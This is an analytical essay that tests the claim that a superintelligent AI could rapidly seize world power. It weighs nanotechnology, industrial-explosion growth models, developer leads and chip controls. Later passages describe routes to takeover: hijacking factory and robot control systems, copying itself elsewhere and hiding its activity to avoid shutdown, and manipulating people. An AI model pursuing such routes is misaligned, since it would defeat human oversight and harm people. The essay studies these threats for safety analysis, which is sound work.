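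AlphaFold's success is also a problem for the 2001 argument, in which solving protein folding led almost directly to nanotechnology. Six years after AlphaFold 2, researchers can predict and even design many proteins, but they have not built a nanofactory. A superintelligence might make much better use of the same knowledge. But if folding was the hardest step, the remaining steps should have been easier than they have proved so far.

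Finally, an AI might not need nanotechnology. *For FAI*, a forum post from around 2013 by someone with a background in materials science, doubts that nanoassemblers are practical. It compares making one from ordinary chemicals to building a Lego model by shaking the box while blindfolded. Yet its author is convinced that an AI could take control of the Earth by older methods, such as manipulating people and rigging elections. A commenter adds that nanotechnology is only one of a dozen technologies an AI might use, so at least one of them is likely to work.

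If there were twelve such technologies, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 72%. But their chances would not be independent, because most new technologies require experiments, and slow experiments would delay them all. Manipulating people avoids this problem, but it would give the AI a different kind of power from the one Yudkowsky described in 2001, because an AI that ruled through human institutions would still depend on people to run the power stations and make the chips.

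Living things are the best evidence that small self-copying machines are possible. Bacteria build copies of themselves from simple materials, some in as little as 20 minutes. Living things also show what such machines may be like when they work in water. They make frequent errors, need constant repair, and have not turned the whole planet into copies of themselves in more than three billion years. Engineers are not bound by the limits of evolution, and a jet flies faster than any bird. But building a jet takes an industry, and Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to do without one.

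### Estimating how hard a technology is

All of these arguments depend on how much work a particular technology would take, which almost nobody has tried to estimate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes this criticism of the whole discussion. Its example is Ajeya Cotra's forecast that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft approaching the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch finds it quite plausible that AI will improve very fast once it automates AI research, but it sees little work on the forecast's other assumption, that a shortage of good researchers is mainly what holds such technologies back.

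Epoch proposes studying this in three steps. Researchers would first choose one technology and define it exactly. They would then state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, and what robots or laboratories they can use. Finally, they would estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. By changing the assumptions, researchers could see which ones affect the estimate most.

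Engineers have long done something similar without AI. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch acknowledges that it chose successful examples and that a list of failures might look much worse. Such calculations are also better at showing that something can be done than at predicting when, and the third link depends on timing. Epoch knows of only one public study that adds explicit assumptions about AI, a design by Damon Binder for solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour.

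To answer the common objection that nobody can model a mind much more intelligent than their own, Epoch models AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If a billion of them could develop nanotechnology within a few years, so could a billion AIs that are more intelligent. A negative result would be less informative, because a superintelligence might find a way that human experts would miss, but it would still show which extra ability the forecast depends on.

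Here is a crude example of such an estimate for nanotechnology. Suppose that a nanofactory is 200 rounds of experiment away, each building on the last. That figure is invented, but nobody has a better one. At one round a month, people would need almost 17 years. An AI that completed a round every day would need 200 days. If it also learned ten times as much from each round, it would need 20 rounds, or 20 days. To finish within a couple of weeks, as Yudkowsky expected in 1999, it would need even fewer rounds or shorter ones.

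### Waiting for a drug to work

AI has already sped up the design of some new drugs, but people still have to wait for the drugs to be tested. One example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI identified the protein the drug acts on and helped design the molecule. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

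*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's timetable, showing which stages take the most time.

| Stage | Planned dates | Length | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 months | Finding suitable patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics |
| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 months | Biology: each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks |
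| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 months | Regulation |
| Official review | March 2030 to September 2030 | 6 months | Regulation |

Regulation directly accounts for about nine of the 48 months, and biology for about twelve. Recruitment takes the longest, at more than two years, and depends partly on organisation. With twice as many sites, the company might recruit its patients in about half the time.

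The division is less clean than the table suggests, because regulators also require the large trial. Without them, the company could sell the drug now, but it would not know whether the drug works over a longer period. In the earlier trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, so 12 weeks is too short to tell whether the drug changes the course of the disease. Even without regulators, finding out would take a longer trial, and it would need hundreds of patients because the disease progresses at different speeds in different people.

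More intelligence would help most with designing the drug, which is already fast. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Proffitt that AI can produce a drug candidate from scratch in 9 to 18 months, after which "you're moving with the speed of traffic." The company identified the protein at the end of 2019, so almost eleven years will have passed by the planned approval date. Designing the drug instantly would have saved a year and a half at most. A superintelligence might save more by choosing a better drug, or by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts how patients will do after a year. But to prove that the sign was reliable, it would first need data from patients who had been followed for a year.

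Nanotechnology could move much faster than medicine, because an AI seeking power would not apply for approval and a machine that never enters a human body does not need a year of observation. The limit would instead be the time it takes to build a part, test it and find out what went wrong. This may take hours for a few atoms on silicon and much longer for a complete machine.

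## From designs to factories, robots and energy

Without self-copying nanotechnology, an AI would need larger machines to turn its designs into physical capacity, and those machines require steel, chips, electricity and buildings. The fourth link then depends on how fast ordinary industry could grow once it no longer needed human workers.

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Together, the mines, power stations and factories would make more of the whole network. Many machines would make only parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to make a complete copy of itself.

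Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this growth to begin after the explosion in AI's abilities and to be slower at first. Developers have far more data on office work than on physical work, so they will probably automate office work first. A company that has trained an AI can also run millions of copies almost at once, but making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and most of its figures are very uncertain.

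### People first, then robots

"The Industrial Explosion" divides such an explosion into three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone each worker wears and giving advice at every step. Once people are working as efficiently as they can, robots take over. In the last stage, nanotechnology could speed up growth further, because smaller machines can generally copy themselves faster.

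Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold in the stage when AI directs people, and the forum summary of *The industrial explosion* gives the timing as "within a few years". They get the tenfold figure by multiplying three gains and rounding down.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average workers become as productive as the best | 2 | US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour; within a firm, the best produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
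| Average firms become as well run as the best | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | 2 | A guess |

The first two gains probably overlap, since a firm may be more productive because it employs better workers. It may also have better machines, which advice from an AI would not supply. On the third gain, a commenter on the forum version of *The industrial explosion* suspects that many office workers would rather live on benefits than take factory jobs. Another commenter thinks the estimate may be too low, because it assumes that few workers are many times better than average.

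A more serious problem is that production needs more than workers. Someone who assembles cars twice as fast needs twice as many parts, and the factories that make those parts need more steel and electricity. Multiplying output by ten would require roughly ten times the materials, so better-directed workers alone could not achieve it. Even if they could, it would be a one-time gain of a little over three doublings, and further growth would depend on robots.

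### A doubling in about a year

Davidson and Hadshar then ask how long a fully automated industry would take to double the number of robots, using today's physical technology but with plentiful AI to control it. They estimate this with two methods, and both give about a year.

One method compares the value factories add each year with what the factories are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value each year, and all of that value goes into new factories, the stock of factories doubles in a year. Davidson and Hadshar write that US manufacturing added $2.6bn of value in 2022 using $5.4bn of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. They suppose that better management by AI would cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

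Those dollar figures should be in trillions. NIST (2024), from the US standards institute, gives $2.6 trillion for manufacturing value added in 2022, and NIST's *U.S. Production* gives $2.9 trillion for 2025. The error does not affect the result, because both numbers are wrong by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

The doubling time depends more on what counts as capital. According to NIST, a third of the net capital stock of US manufacturing is intellectual property, such as research and software, which robots would not have to rebuild. If the $5.4 trillion includes it, the physical part is about $3.6 trillion and the doubling time falls to 17 months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* puts the property, plant and equipment of manufacturing corporations at only $2.4 trillion in late 2025. Using that figure would give a doubling time of ten months, but it is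 low because company accounts usually record old buildings at their original cost. The baseline doubling time, without any allowance for AI, could therefore be anywhere from ten months to two years.

The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as productively, might do $240,000 worth of work. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because rapid growth would require building new factories in a hurry, which is expensive. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

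This method values a robot's work at today's wages, which are high because workers are scarce. If there were a billion robots, another one would earn much less. Also, a robot that has earned its purchase price has earned enough to buy another from an existing industry with spare capacity, but it hasn't made a copy of itself.

The results are plausible as rough orders of magnitude, but the note is inconsistent about them. Its main text suggests a doubling time of around a year, while an appendix concludes "on the order of a few years". The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and products in high demand, such as solar panels and smartphones, have doubled in about two years.

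### Binder's 402 industries

Estimates of growth that consider only manufacturing can be too high because they leave out the industries that supply it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine can either make one more machine a year or run a power station that supplies enough electricity for one machine to do so. If no machines were needed to generate electricity, every machine could make another and the stock would grow by 100% a year. If the machines also have to generate their own electricity, half of them must run power stations, and the stock grows by only 50% a year.

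Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, does this calculation for the whole US economy in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, such as the ore, electricity and machinery bought by an aluminium smelter. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

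Binder starts from the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries. He replaces human labour with robots and computer chips and assumes that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods. He then applies a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, which gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest everything they produce. The mix of industries that achieves this rate contains much more machinery, metal and construction than the present economy does.

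At that rate, output doubles roughly every year, mainly because so much of it is reinvested. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since there is no point in building more factories without people to staff them. If factories could make their own workers, many more would be worth building. Binder finds that output would still double in well under two years after allowing for construction delays, and in 20 months if only half of it were reinvested.

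Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy he models still takes a year to double. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the result. The pace of growth depends mainly on the heavy equipment behind them, so a robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast industry grows.

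The actual economy would start more slowly, because it has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. When Binder models the transition with a simpler table of 71 sectors, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity production takes about four years to double, because power stations are expensive and the country already needs a lot of them. It then doubles again in another two years. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

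This is much better evidence than the ratio for manufacturing alone, but using it here requires a very large extrapolation. Leontief's steel forecast covered five years of ordinary growth, so its success does not show that the tables would still hold for an economy doubling every year. The tables also measure industries in dollars, and prices would change enormously. Binder thinks the actual rate would probably be higher, because present methods suit human workers and nobody has designed a factory for an economy in which labour is almost free.

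The yearly doubling is also a maximum for those methods, not a forecast of what people would choose to do. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder answers people who expect regulation to prevent it by saying that the profits would be enormous and some country would always allow it.

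The calculation also begins only when AI can do all the work. In August 2026, Binder wrote that current systems were "not close" to this, and he gave folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes as examples of what robots could do with their hands. He does not think a few remaining human tasks would matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. But this assumes that those workers could all learn the remaining task.

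### From years to weeks

A doubling time of a year is much too slow for the 2001 claim, which holds only if industry speeds up as it grows. Davidson and Hadshar expect that it would, because products usually become cheaper as companies make more of them. If robots cost half as much to make, they can multiply twice as fast. In the whole economy, production has to double about three times for costs to halve. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy figure for robots and suggest between one and five doublings.

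Suppose industry takes a year to double in size at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, and the next three take a year and a half. Industry reaches weekly doublings after 18 doublings, which take almost six years. This would take about two years if the doubling time halved after every doubling, and almost ten if it halved after every five.

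Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast robots could eventually multiply. A fruit fly takes about seven days to grow from egg to adult and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population in ideal conditions can double within days. Rats can double in about six weeks. Bacteria double even faster, but they leave bacteria out because such simple organisms may be unable to build complicated machines. They conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

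This is the weakest part of the note. Flies and rats multiply quickly because they eat food that other organisms have already made. They do not mine ore, smelt metal or build power stations, so their doubling times leave out most of what an industry has to do. The figure for rats comes from a school biology textbook. Animals also do not show how fast a machine could possibly copy itself, and a commenter on *The industrial explosion* asks why evolution should have found the fastest way.

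Davidson and Hadshar check whether the Earth could support enough robots to reach such speeds. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be a hundred trillion of them, about a billion times the number of humanoid robots that companies had made by 2025. Extending the trend in costs to that many robots gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones, and less than a second on optimistic ones. Nothing could build a factory in less than a second, so the trend must break down at some point, but the calculation does not show where.

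### Solar panels that pay for themselves in days

Energy sets a firmer limit. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days to generate as much energy as went into making it. If panels supply all the energy for making more panels, their number cannot double in less than about seven days. This is shorter than ten days because each new panel immediately starts supplying energy to make others. An economy that runs on such panels cannot keep growing faster than the number of panels does.

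With present methods, this limit is severe. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* estimates that in an all-electric economy powered by ordinary solar farms, replacing the power industry would take about 1.6 years of its own output, far longer than for steel or machine tools. He therefore designs a system that uses as little material as possible. Its panels would last one year instead of about 25, because in an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel would have reproduced itself many times over by then.

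The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The light-absorbing layers are half a micrometre thick. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry it 1,000 kilometres. The system generates as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Including the energy needed to build the factories and the time materials spend in production raises the shortest doubling time to about 16 days. Other versions, including ones with slow deliveries between factories, have doubling times between ten days and a month.

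Nobody has built any of this. The light-absorbing cells are not yet in large-scale production, and one catalyst in the battery has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, while the design requires a year. Some of the equipment is also far lighter than today's equivalent. In Binder's design, the final delivery fleet takes 38 days to carry as much energy, in the form of goods, as was used to build the fleet, compared with 732 days for today's trucking industry.

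The estimate shows that a shortage of energy need not prevent industry from doubling within weeks, but not that industry as a whole could double that fast. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than energy does. He thinks even nanotechnology would take weeks to double because it would have to store and transmit power, though he can't rule out several days if it did everything locally.

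### Chips, ores and building time

Chips are a small part of the cost of Binder's economy, but they could still hold up the rest of it if chipmaking cannot expand quickly. Chipmaking has long supply chains and needs very elaborate equipment. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* puts today's semiconductor industry at 235 days and aluminium smelting at 38, by the same measure that gives 732 days for trucking. Binder says complex products are harder to analyse from basic physics than energy or metals. Input-output tables can show how much equipment a chip industry owns, but not how long it would take to train the first automated factory to produce working chips.

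Ores look like a smaller problem. Binder finds that even large increases in mining costs would barely slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of US output. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning so much would badly damage the climate. Switching to solar and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

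Some rarer materials would run short sooner. His light solar panels would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts of capacity, five or six times the world's present power use. Seawater contains more iodine, and he thinks designs without caesium should be possible. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* objects that the prices of energy and raw materials would soar as soon as automated factories began buying them. That would slow growth in the early years, but high prices would also pay for more mines and power stations.

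These models conflict most clearly with present experience on construction time. *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to design and build, while a high-voltage power line routinely takes seven to ten years or more. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive. If every new line took seven years, an economy could not double its electricity supply in four years, as in Binder's transition.

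Much of that time goes on permits, route planning and lawsuits, and some of the wait for transformers is probably a queue at the few factories that make them. An automated economy could shorten both if governments allowed it or could not stop it. Davidson and Hadshar point to Tesla's factory in Shanghai as evidence that determined builders can finish a large plant in under a year. But an industry that doubled every week would double 26 times during even a six-month build, so it would have to consist of things that take days to build.

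### Ten doublings

Suppose an AI controls 0.1% of the world's industrial capital and uses it only to build more. Ten doublings multiply its capital by 1,024, which gives it about as much as the whole world has now. This takes ten years at one doubling a year, or ten weeks at one a week. If the rest of the world kept growing by 3% a year, an AI doubling its capital yearly would need only about five months longer to catch up.

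Even 0.1% is a lot to start with. The United States accounts for about 15% of world manufacturing, according to NIST. If other countries use as much physical capital per dollar of output, the world's factories and their equipment are worth about $24 trillion, and 0.1% of that is $24 billion. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan gave the AI a small basement laboratory. If the AI started with $1 million of equipment, it would need about 25 doublings to match the world total.

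| Time for each doubling | 10 doublings, from 0.1% | 25 doublings, from about $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 25 years |
| 16 days, as for Binder's solar system | 5 months | 13 months |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 6 months |
| 1 day | 10 days | 25 days |

If the AI's industry takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first ten doublings take five years and four months, and the next fifteen take only another seven months. Most of the wait therefore comes while the industry is still small and easy to stop. An AI might shorten that period by buying equipment from the rest of the economy, but only until it needed more than others could sell.

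Matching the world's industry is only a yardstick. An AI with much better weapons might need far less, and one that only wanted to do damage might need hardly any. But the 2001 claim was that an AI could gain near-absolute physical power within weeks or even hours of takeoff, which would require a doubling time of about a week or less. The best evidence on existing production methods supports a doubling time of a year. Binder's solar system comes much closer to a week, but only if we assume decades of engineering progress, which the AI would have to achieve first.

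### Using what already exists

These figures all concern new capacity. An AI could also use existing machines by paying for access, persuading people to help, or breaking into the computers that control the machines. Yudkowsky's 2001 route began this way, with commercial laboratories filling orders for DNA and protein. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage applies the same approach on a much larger scale, with AI directing people who work in existing factories. They also expect companies to convert some of those factories to making robots, which would speed up the early doublings.

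Taking over existing industrial capacity could be much faster than building more. Growing from 0.1% to 1% of the world's industrial capital takes more than three doublings, or over three years at one doubling a year. An AI could gain influence over the same amount of existing capacity in the time it took to sign contracts, win over a few executives or get past a company's security. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* suggests that an AI would do better to commandeer an old factory and some old drones than to teach people new tasks.

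How much physical power an AI could gain by taking over existing machines depends on how much of the world already runs on software. Another commenter points out that if human-level AI existed now, Tesla's whole fleet could drive itself, because the company already has the cars and lacks only the software. In a world with hundreds of millions of robots, an AI that broke into their control systems could do physical work almost everywhere. In 2026, most of the machines it could take over would stop working without their human operators.

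Relying on existing capacity also leaves the AI dependent on people. Money is useful only as long as sellers accept it, and very large orders drive up prices and attract attention. Supporters can change their minds. People can disconnect a hijacked factory or stop delivering parts, and it will not run for long without repairs and electricity. An AI might hide what it was doing or make people afraid to resist, but it would still need most of them to keep going to work.

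Binder makes a similar point about governments, which have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. This need has given citizens some leverage, which full automation would remove. In the same way, people would have some leverage over an AI for as long as it needed their work.

To escape that dependence, the AI would have to replace those people with machines, which would again mean waiting for industry to grow. The wait would be shorter if the AI could use existing factories. Starting with a tenth of the world's factories, it could match the present total after a little over three doublings instead of ten. At one doubling a year, that would take over three years, and the AI would still need people's cooperation for much of that time.

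## Whether the leader would outrun everyone else

While an AI spent years building its own industry, rival AIs, companies and governments would be improving their technology too. The AI's power over them would depend on how far ahead it stayed. The fifth link in Yudkowsky's argument is that it would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up or stop it.

Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, and it has to be large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the leader may also have to be safe from every attack, including future ones. The standard is also relative, because a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

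### Takeoff time and head start

Bostrom compares how long takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next one when takeoff begins. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, Katja Grace (2014) reports that in some historical examples the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead. If takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader becomes superintelligent before the rival's takeoff begins. With the same lead but a ten-year takeoff, the two are at nearly the same stage throughout, and others have time to join them.

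If a follower takes the same path as the leader but L months later, and ability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

| Time for each doubling | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 1-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 1 week | 8,192 times | 67 million times | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times |

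An AI can therefore be far ahead in thinking but only slightly ahead in physical means. Suppose its research ability doubles every month but its number of factories doubles once a year, the rate that present production methods might support. After a six-month head start, it would be 64 times as good at research as its rival but have only 1.4 times as many factories, if both started with the same number. But a company that began with 0.1% of the world's industrial capital would have only about 0.14% of the original total after six months.

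A lead in self-improvement would matter more for some kinds of power than for others. Cyberattacks are software, so an AI's ability to carry them out could improve as fast as its thinking does. Military and industrial power would also depend on factory output, because missiles, drones and the equipment in power stations have to be manufactured.

If growth accelerates, the same head start gives a larger advantage over time. In the accelerating case worked out earlier, where the first doubling takes six months and each later one is 13% shorter, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2.2 after one year, about 10 after three years and 76 after three and a half. Bostrom similarly argued that a project that starts its takeoff before the leader has finished may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

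But the follower reaches every stage six months after the leader unless someone prevents it. When the leader's progress slows, perhaps because its software is close to the limit, the gap in capability shrinks again. A leader that wants lasting power has to use those six months to stop its rivals or to gain something they cannot copy.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

One way to measure a lead is to compare models that companies keep on their own computers with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi's score equalled one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

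Other measures give similar or longer gaps. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the fairer comparison.

These gaps are short, and the leader's closest rivals, other companies with closed models, may trail by even less. But a small gap in ability today could become a large one during a takeoff, even if the follower were no further behind in time. The length of task that the best models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, a leader 93 days ahead can complete tasks 1.7 times as long as the follower can. If progress were ten times as fast and the follower stayed 93 days behind,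 the leader's tasks would be about 200 times as long.

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

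Broader figures, which represent the two countries better than two sites can, also favour the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates from Epoch's data that China has around 11% of the world's AI computing, measured by electrical power. The gap looks smallest in the power capacity of all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, give 56 gigawatts for the United States and over 24 for China.

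No single AI developer has close to the entire American share of the world's AI computing power. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that computing power, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents out of about 16 million.

Suppose a developer has a tenth of the world's AI chips. To do as much thinking as all other AIs combined, its software would have to be nine times as efficient as theirs. If efficiency kept doubling about every four and a half months, as it has recently, a six-month lead would make the developer's software only 2.5 times as efficient. If efficiency doubled every month, the same lead would let the developer do seven times as much thinking as everyone else. This comparison covers only the amount of thinking,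 and a more intelligent AI might need less of it.

### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

Rivals can copy a method without stealing anything. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model spent longer thinking. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this graph alone made similar systems far easier to reproduce. Rivals can also pay for access to a model and train their own on its outputs, a technique called distillation. A company can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but then it can't earn money by selling access to that model.

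A rival could close the gap faster by stealing the leader's work. A country that wants its own nuclear programme has to build reactors and obtain fissile material, but a commenter on Katja Grace's guide observes that an AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. Bostrom thought that a rival closely watching the leader might still need months to change its approach. The same commenter asks why someone with access to the leader's code could not run it at once. Another commenter replies that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit the rival's computers.

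Secrecy may become easier once AI does the research. Human researchers change jobs, talk to friends and sometimes spy for other governments, but a developer could keep its AI researchers inside one data centre. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* therefore expects leaks and spying to fall sharply, and expects hacking to fail against a target with much better AI. This seems right for a developer that already has a large lead. Before it has that lead, people still know the important methods, and one stolen copy of a model could give a rival most of what it needs.

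Developers may also be further ahead than people can tell from their products. Raschka points out that developers may have used private models to reach the scores he compares at an earlier date. During a takeoff, a company that used each new model for its own research for months before selling it would have a much larger lead than outsiders could see.

Governments can lengthen a lead by restricting chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the United States issued a rule against remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their users. Such access had supplied up to a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the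 Edge Over China in AI* (2026). Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that the limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027. But enforcement is imperfect. American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China despite earlier controls.

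### Outgrowing the rest of the world

An AI leader might come to dominate through economic growth, without fighting. Forethought asks whether the leading country's economy could become larger than all others combined, though it calls its answers speculative. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But AI and robots would let a country turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so larger economies might grow faster.

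For example, if one country's economy starts twice as large as another's and both grow according to the earlier equation with p = 2, the smaller will not quite have doubled by the time the larger has grown tenfold. The larger economy will then be eleven times the size of the smaller one.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that level, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce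 more than half.

The most convincing objection is that other countries could copy the leader. Most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are outside whichever country leads in AI, so its companies could earn enormous sums by selling their AI's advice abroad. An American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would then build more robots there. To keep America's lead, its government would have to forbid many such sales, which would make American companies poorer in the short run. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

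If a country did get far ahead, it might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be far richer than one confined to this planet.

A single company could keep secrets more easily but would start with far less. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. In those nine months, the company's capital would grow to $512 trillion if it doubled every month, but only to $1.7 trillion if it doubled every year. Forethought thinks monthly doublings are unlikely soon after human-level AI, but considers them more plausible after a software intelligence explosion, according to a later note in the article.

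In Katja Grace's guide, Paul Christiano estimates that a small group with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. To gain that much from a six-month lead, its productivity would have to double every two weeks. A company that already spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain, so the growth of AI companies has weakened this objection. One commenter replied that a project could dominate without producing most of the global output, for example by defeating the world's armies. Christiano instead expected governments to use force to confiscate the assets of a company that became economically dominant.

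All of this assumes drastic growth, but in a RAND model of economic growth, adopting AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. An economy with that advantage would take about 19 years to double in size relative to a rival. CNAS (2026), a report from an American defence think tank, adds that a country with human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength and influence, and might fail. RAND (2026) describes five separate AI races, including races to develop the technology, to use it in the armed forces and to spread it through the economy, so a country that won one could still lose another.

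### What could stop a leader

The simplest way to stop an AI is to turn off its computers. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. The developer, the cloud company and the electricity supplier could therefore each shut an AI down. An AI that expected this might first copy itself elsewhere, hide what it was doing, or persuade people that they could not do without its services. But a few hidden copies would survive more easily than a large research effort, which would need many specialised chips. Most of those chips belong to a handful of companies that governments have power over.

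Nuclear weapons might protect other countries even from an opponent with far more advanced AI, because those countries could still destroy its cities. In *The free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Superintelligence might find hidden submarines, interfere with launch orders, or design much better missile defences. But missile defence would have to be almost perfect, since a system that stopped 99% of 1,000 warheads would still let ten through. The leader would also have to build the sensors and interceptors, and its lead in manufacturing may be small.

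The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is a partial test. It lasted four years, longer than any present lead in AI, and the United States did not use it to take over the world. Commenters on Katja Grace's guide disagree about whether it could have. One thinks early attacks on Soviet cities might have succeeded. Another points out that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

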